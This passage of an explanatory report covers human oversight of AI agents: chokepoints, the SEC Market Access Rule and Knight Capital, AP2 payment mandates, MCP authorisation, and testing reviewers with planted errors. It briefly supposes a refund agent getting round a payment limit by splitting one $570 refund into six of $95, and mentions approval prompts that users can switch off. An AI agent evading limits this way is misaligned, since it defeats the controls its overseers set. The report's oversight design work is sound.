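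### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

The laws described so far assume that a competent person with enough authority can provide a useful check. Green (2022) disputes this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and material on two controversial risk assessment tools. The documents restricted solely automated decisions, stressed that officials could overrule the software, or required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people cannot reliably do what any of these approaches requires.

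His second criticism is that the policies help governments justify tools they should not use. A welfare agency, for example, might consider software that wrongly flags 1,000 people a year for fraud. Officials might otherwise reject it as too inaccurate, but they approve it because a caseworker will check every flag. If the caseworkers catch one mistake in five, 800 people a year still face a false accusation, and the agency can blame the caseworkers for the mistakes they missed.

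Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers add a person without working out what that person is for. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well, so they combine the two and expect to get the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether people or algorithms should make a decision, and they admit that they disagree with each other about it.

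The combination can also have the weaknesses of both. The EDPS uses the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing had an automatic system make routine adjustments to the aircraft's stabiliser and expected pilots to deal with anything unusual. But the pilots had too little training and information to overrule the system reliably in an emergency, which contributed to two fatal crashes.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish several roles a person might have, such as correcting errors, taking over when the system fails, giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, accepting responsibility, and slowing the process down. A person can also be there only as proof that somebody did something, and Tom comes closest to this role.

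The roles need different resources. If Tom is there to correct the ranking, he needs more time and probably should not see it before he reviews the applicants. If he is there so that applicants can put their case to a human, the ten-second reviews waste his time. He could use the same three hours to talk to eleven rejected applicants for fifteen minutes each. Crootof and colleagues want regulators to choose the human's role and then regulate the whole system of people and machines, as they do for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices.

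### Showing that the review works first

Green may be too pessimistic about human oversight. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, ordinary people blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond their instructions. That rate would be poor for a safety system, but it is still quite useful. Review can also be worthwhile even when it does not improve accuracy, because people may reasonably want someone to hear their side before they lose a benefit or a job.

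Newer rules such as California's also address some of his criticism, since they specify what a reviewer must know and be able to do. But a recruiter could meet all three of California's conditions and still miss most of the ranking's mistakes. The rule describes how she should work but does not require anyone to measure how many errors she catches.

Green would require government agencies to measure this before they adopt a tool. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the proposed oversight works. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency could not use the tool. Otherwise, it would then have to publish its case and get democratic approval. Robodebt would have struggled at the first stage because the department's own pilot produced such poor results.

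But the officials behind Robodebt also kept legal doubts from ministers, and a written justification depends on the honesty of the people who write it. Institutional oversight can also be as nominal as Tom's. When England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the EDPS. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Green's requirement of approval, not just consultation, addresses that weakness, though it would also slow the adoption of tools that work well.

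His second stage is hard to apply to private companies, since no legislature could vote on every employer's hiring software. The first stage is easier to apply. Tom's employer could put 40 deliberately misranked applicants into Tom's queue and count how many he corrects. If he corrected four, the employer could not honestly present his review as a safeguard, and would know this before rejecting anyone.

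## Where a human checkpoint can be enforced

Planting misranked applicants in Tom's queue would show his employer how many errors he catches, but not whether some rejections bypass his queue. To make sure none do, the employer needs a chokepoint, a point that every action of a given kind must pass through, where the employer can enforce a rule or a human checkpoint.

### Six places for a check

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and decides whether to pay. The shop could put a check at any of six points between the model and the customer's money:

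| Where the check is | Must every refund pass it? | Who can switch it off? | What does the approver see? | How many cases reach a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | No, the model can lose or misread it | Anyone who edits the instructions | Only what the agent reports | However many the agent asks about |
| Permission prompt | Only refunds made through that host program | Often the user, with one click | Usually the agent's own request | All of them, or none after "don't ask again" |
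| Tool server | Only refunds made with that tool | Whoever runs the server | The order record, if the server fetches it | Those that the server's rules hold back |
| Issue of credentials | Yes, if there is no other way into the payment system | An administrator | The access requested, not the refunds | A few a month |
| Action system (the shop's payment system) | Yes | Its administrators | The payment system's own records | Those above its limits |
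| Counterparty (the outside firm that processes the payment) | Yes, if the shop uses only that firm | Nobody at the shop | The firm's own records, but not the reason for the refund | The few that the firm questions |

The payment system is the best place for a firm limit because every refund passes through it, whichever program sends the request. The local controllers that checked settings at Google's cooling plants held a similar position. But a payment system holds only amounts and order numbers, so it cannot check whether a lamp arrived broken. The shop still needs a person or an agent to judge that, and a limit to cap the loss when the judgment is wrong.

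Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* makes the related argument that a well-trained model can still do harm through a poorly configured host, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Users of Anthropic's apps can set each kind of action to run freely, require approval or stay blocked. This suits someone who wants an agent to read her calendar but not send invitations. It protects an employer less, because the person who finds the prompts annoying may also be able to turn them off.

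### Limits on stock orders, and how Knight Capital lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a compulsory chokepoint for stockbrokers' orders when it adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that a broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or look like duplicates. The rule covers every order, whether a trader types it or a computer generates it. If any electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade, the checks must be automatic.

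The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) also limits who can switch the check off. It puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions. A customer cannot raise its own credit limit during the day, and neither can another company in the broker's group.

Under this system, people choose the limits instead of approving individual orders. They record their reasons for those limits and review the controls at least once a year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

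The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lacked adequate controls at the point where orders left the firm. According to the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied, a technician installing new code in July 2012 missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, a setting that Knight had reused for the new code switched on the old program instead.

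The old program should have stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares and had not retested the program, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades.

Several people at Knight could have noticed the fault. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails identifying it, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. After trading opened at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits, lagged when trading was heavy, and could not stop an order. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those servers too.

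Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. It ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If all of them went into that account at an even rate, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so a connected limit would have stopped the trading within a second, while even an attentive person with a better screen would have needed minutes.

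Knight lost more than $460 million and later paid $12 million to settle the first case under the Market Access Rule, according to the SEC (2013). Knight had no working check even though it bore the cost of its own error, unlike an insurer, which saves money when it wrongly denies a claim. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm met the rule, after an assessment that mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The assessment did not cover what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market. It fixed that desk's system without checking whether others could make similar mistakes.

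Limits also weaken over time. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, from the brokerage industry's own regulator, lists common failings at firms, such as setting unreasonable thresholds and letting a trading venue set limits that the broker should control. It also tells firms to make sure that temporarily raised limits return to their original values. The fraud manager at Ines's bank, who turned on auto-accept during a wave of thefts, needed a similar rule.

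FINRA's 2026 oversight report is less specific about AI agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the report suggests that brokers monitor which systems an agent can access, define when a person oversees it, log its actions and restrict what it can do.

### A refund agent with 5,000 cases a day

The shop's agent handles 5,000 refund requests a day, worth about $177,000 in total. To keep the example simple, assume that it proposes to pay them all. The shop can set a limit in its payment system and hold anything larger until a person approves it. If each review takes four minutes, the choice looks like this:

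| Hold refunds of | Cases a person reviews | Hours of review a day | Share of the money reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 5,000 | 333 | 100% |
| $20 or more | 2,000 | 133 | 80% |
| $50 or more | 800 | 53 | 58% |
| $100 or more | 300 | 20 | 38% |
| $200 or more | 100 | 7 | 23% |

The shop chooses $100, which keeps four reviewers busy for five hours each. They review only 6% of the cases, but those cases account for more than a third of the money. An automated check, like the one that caught 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, could screen the other 4,700 cases.

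A customer then discovers that the agent accepts any report of a missing item. She makes 40 claims of $95 and collects $3,800, and no person reviews any of them. The agent could also get around the limit without a dishonest customer. If the payment system holds a $570 refund, the agent may complete its task by sending six refunds of $95 instead.

A daily limit on each customer's total refunds closes this gap. Suppose the payment system holds any refund that would take a customer's total for the day above $150. The first $95 refund goes through, but the second would bring the total to $190, so it goes to a reviewer. The system should count refunds by payment card as well as by account, because opening 40 accounts is easier than getting 40 cards. The total also has to include store credit and replacement goods if the agent can issue them.

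An organised group with 200 accounts and 200 cards could still take $19,000 a day, so the shop also needs a cap on the total the agent can refund each day. Refunds below $100 normally add up to about $109,000 a day, so the shop might stop automatic payment at $130,000 to allow for busy days. That cap limits the loss to about $21,000 on a normal day, but the group's $19,000 would fit under it and add up to $570,000 in a month. To catch the fraud, somebody has to notice that the daily total is running 17% above normal.

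The cap also creates extra work when the cause is innocent. If a courier strike takes the total to $130,000 by 3 p.m. and another 1,500 requests arrive, reviewing them individually would take 100 hours. A manager could instead check a sample and raise the cap, as long as the higher cap expires at midnight.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish between overseers who correct individual outputs as they occur and those who monitor the system over longer periods. The shop needs a reviewer to check individual refunds, because an analyst looking at weekly totals cannot tell whether one lamp was broken. It also needs the analyst, because a reviewer handling one $95 refund cannot see the other 199.

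### Signed mandates for agents that spend money

When an agent spends its user's money, the business being paid can also check what the user agreed to. Google announced an open standard for this, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000.

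If the user is available, the merchant signs the final order and the user approves that exact order and its payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the approval to happen on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may run. The items and price therefore come from the merchant's signed order rather than the agent's description of it, which avoids some of the problems with permission prompts that hide an action's effect.

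If the user will be away, she signs a mandate in advance that sets out her conditions. The agent then finds tickets and signs the order with its own key. The merchant checks the order against her conditions, and the firm that supplies the payment details checks the payment. Both must run these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI elsewhere. An order for $1,150 fails these checks even if a persuasive website misled the agent. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require her to come back and confirm.

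The mandate enforces only the conditions the user signed. Two seats behind a pillar for $990 would satisfy a $1,000 limit. The agent drafts the conditions, so the user needs to read them before signing. AP2 also lets one company play every role in a purchase. If the company that runs the agent also runs the approval screen and supplies the payment details, a fault in its systems could affect several checks at once.

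Another rule prohibits the agent from using the same advance mandate for several orders, because reuse would turn a $1,000 limit into $1,000 per order. But the rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the participant most likely to make this mistake. It would be safer for the payment firm to count spending against each mandate, for the same reason that the shop's payment system, not the refund agent, should keep the daily total.

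AP2 is a chokepoint only if the agent has no other way to pay. An agent with a browser and a saved card number can still buy from an ordinary website. To prevent that, the user could keep the card number away from the agent, or the card issuer could refuse payments without a mandate.

### What the rules for connecting agents require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the standard that connects agents to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It does require servers that offer tools to control access, validate requests and limit how often agents can call the tools. This priority is sensible because a server's limit still works after a user has turned off approval prompts. But the standard does not set the limit, so a server could allow 10,000 refunds an hour and still comply.

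Tools can come with labels that describe their behaviour, such as "read-only". The host program must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. Otherwise, a host that skips approval for "read-only" tools might let a mislabelled one delete files.

A server can also pause a tool call to ask for more information, so the shop's refund server could request approval for a $240 refund. But the answer returns through the agent's host program, which someone could configure to answer automatically. The reviewer could more safely approve the refund in the payment system, using a login that the agent does not have.

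A person can also control an agent through its credentials. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), an authorisation server interacts with the user where necessary and issues the access token that the agent presents to a tool server. The Model Context Protocol (2025) requires the agent's side to name the server the token is for. This makes it easier to stop an agent from using a token for the mail server to reach the payment system. A server may also show each agent only the tools it has permission to use. If Dana's assistant had permission only to read email, the server could hide the tool for sending it.

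These protections have a large gap, because authorisation is optional for programs that use the Model Context Protocol. Permissions can also build up during a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the standard, explains that an agent may need extra privileges as it learns more about a task. The July 2026 version of the standard clarifies that the host should preserve the permissions it has already requested when it asks for more. This saves the user from approving everything again, but she may eventually approve a combination of permissions that she would have refused at the start. Credentials that expire when the task ends would limit the problem.

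In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which identifies gaps that organisations must close before using the standard where security is critical. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, these gaps include weak access controls, poor approval workflows and limited audit logging, and the protocol cannot itself enforce a user's consent. McClellan's *What is the NSA MCP security baseline?*, a summary from a software vendor, lists four requirements, including two that directly concern human control: each tool call should have no more permission than it needs, and the log of an agent's actions should reveal any tampering.

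Giving the agent its own identity, instead of Dana's login, helps with both. It also lets her employer revoke the agent's access without locking her out.

### Second approvals, delays and recoverable deletion

Companies used chokepoints for payments and software long before they had AI agents. With dual approval, one employee enters a payment and another releases it, and the bank's system rejects the payment if the same login is used for both steps. This can stop an agent from paying a false invoice only if the agent does not have both logins. The second employee should also check the invoice against something the agent did not supply, such as the original purchase order.

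In protected software deployment, the release system similarly blocks new code until someone other than its author approves it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented Knight's loss. Knight had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, which a colleague with a checklist could have found in minutes. A subtle error in 5,000 lines of code written by an agent is much harder to find, so the same procedure would give less protection.

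If nobody can approve an action in time, the action system can delay it. The shop could hold refunds to newly added cards for 24 hours. Genuine customers would wait a day for their money, but reviewers could cancel suspicious refunds during normal working hours. The refund still goes ahead if nobody reviews it, so a delay works best with an alert or a daily list that somebody is responsible for reading.

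Recoverable deletion, such as a mail server's trash folder, gives the user time to notice a mistaken deletion and undo it. The server has to enforce this, because an agent that can choose between temporary and permanent deletion may choose the wrong one. Keeping deleted data uses some storage, and it is unsuitable for information that the law requires the company to erase promptly. A trash folder does not help with an email sent to the wrong person, but the server could hold outgoing messages for ten minutes.

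### Approving a plan instead of forty steps

Even when a chokepoint sends every case to a reviewer, the reviewer may not examine them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a gate people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all". One remedy is to ask reviewers for fewer and better decisions, as Claude Code does when it presents a plan before starting work.

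Suppose a courier loses 40 of the shop's parcels. The refund agent could ask for 40 separate approvals or present one plan to refund 40 named orders up to $60 each. A reviewer could spend ten minutes checking the plan against the courier's report and notice that three of the parcels have since arrived.

An approved plan doesn't limit what an agent can do unless something enforces it. Mitchell and colleagues describe developers who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. The shop's payment system could enforce the plan by turning the approval into a temporary permission to refund only those 37 orders, at no more than $60 each and $2,220 in total, which expires that evening. The system would hold any attempted refund for a 38th order. This is close to the advance mandate in AP2.

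Approving a plan in advance works when the agent can predict the steps. If a user asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, she cannot approve the repair until the agent has found the cause, so the agent needs a second approval at that point. Agents also increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and Anthropic acknowledges that the user can then no longer follow the work as a single sequence of actions.

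### Testing the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors among the cases that people review. The refund shop could mix six false claims a day into its 300 real ones, which would add 24 minutes of review. The payment system would have to recognise the false claims so that it did not pay any that a reviewer approved.

One day's results would say little about the reviewers' catch rate, because reviewers who catch 70% of bad claims would still catch all six planted ones about 12% of the time. After 20 working days, the shop would have results for 120 planted claims. If its reviewers had caught 84, their true catch rate would probably be between 62% and 78%. That figure applies only to errors like the planted ones, so the shop should base the planted errors on mistakes the agent has made, including those that are hard to catch.

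Planted cases also help interpret the override rate. Suppose reviewers used to reject 8% of the agent's refunds and now reject 3%. The agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. If they still catch 70% of the planted claims, the agent has probably improved. If that rate has fallen to 30%, the shop has a problem with its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest two other warning signs: review times that fall while approvals stay constant, and reviewers who no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

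The shop also needs to check samples from each group of decisions. A second reviewer could examine 20 refunds that people approved, 10 that they rejected, and 50 of the 4,700 that no person saw. At four minutes each, this takes a little over five hours a day. The rejected cases matter because a reviewer who refuses every doubtful claim would do very well at catching planted fraud but would also deny refunds to honest customers. The second reviewer should not see the first decision or the agent's explanation until she has made her own decision.

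The case for these methods is sound, but little direct evidence shows that they reduce harm from AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research in other fields and call for more work on how to apply the monitoring. They warn that an employer could use the data against staff in performance reviews. Reviewers who know the software times them may also leave each case open longer without reading more of it. A shop could reduce that risk by keeping the scores out of pay decisions and, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, using missed tests to trigger a break or more training.

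Evidence about the work of checking AI output supports giving people fewer cases and showing them the results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline grades.

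In the three-month study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the task more interesting, and they valued a feature for sharing cases with colleagues. They still doubted that their work had an effect, and they had some reason to, since the lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Eight tutors are too few for firm conclusions, and the study examined their experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. But it suggests that the refund shop could make an inexpensive improvement by telling reviewers each week what happened to the cases they stopped.

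### A schedule for letting go

Ines's bank lost its reviewers through a series of small changes that nobody approved as a whole. It could have required its risk committee to approve any new write access and any change to a threshold that triggers a freeze. The RealPage judgment requires each landlord to set its own auto-accept limits. A bank can also make its software reject a new limit unless a second person from the committee confirms it. The fraud manager could still change the limit immediately during a wave of thefts, but the old limit would return after 14 days unless the committee had agreed to keep the new one.

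The committee also needs a way to decide when the software can operate with less review. One option is to loosen review in stages. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne medication to new patients without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after the AI issues them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

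The schedule limits what the AI can do, reduces review gradually, and makes clear when each stage ends. But 100 patients are too few to find rare mistakes reliably. If the AI made a harmful choice for 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 included none. By the 500th patient, that chance falls below 1%, although the physician reviews the last 400 only after the AI has issued the prescription. This risk is reasonable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners. The calculation assumes that the physician recognises every harmful choice.

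Weekly sampling reveals new problems slowly. If the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week and the error rate rose to 5%, the first week's sample would have about a one in three chance of containing no errors. An organisation that adopts such a schedule should decide in advance how many errors will return the software to full review. Full review should also resume after a major update to the model, because the review of the first 100 patients covered the old version.
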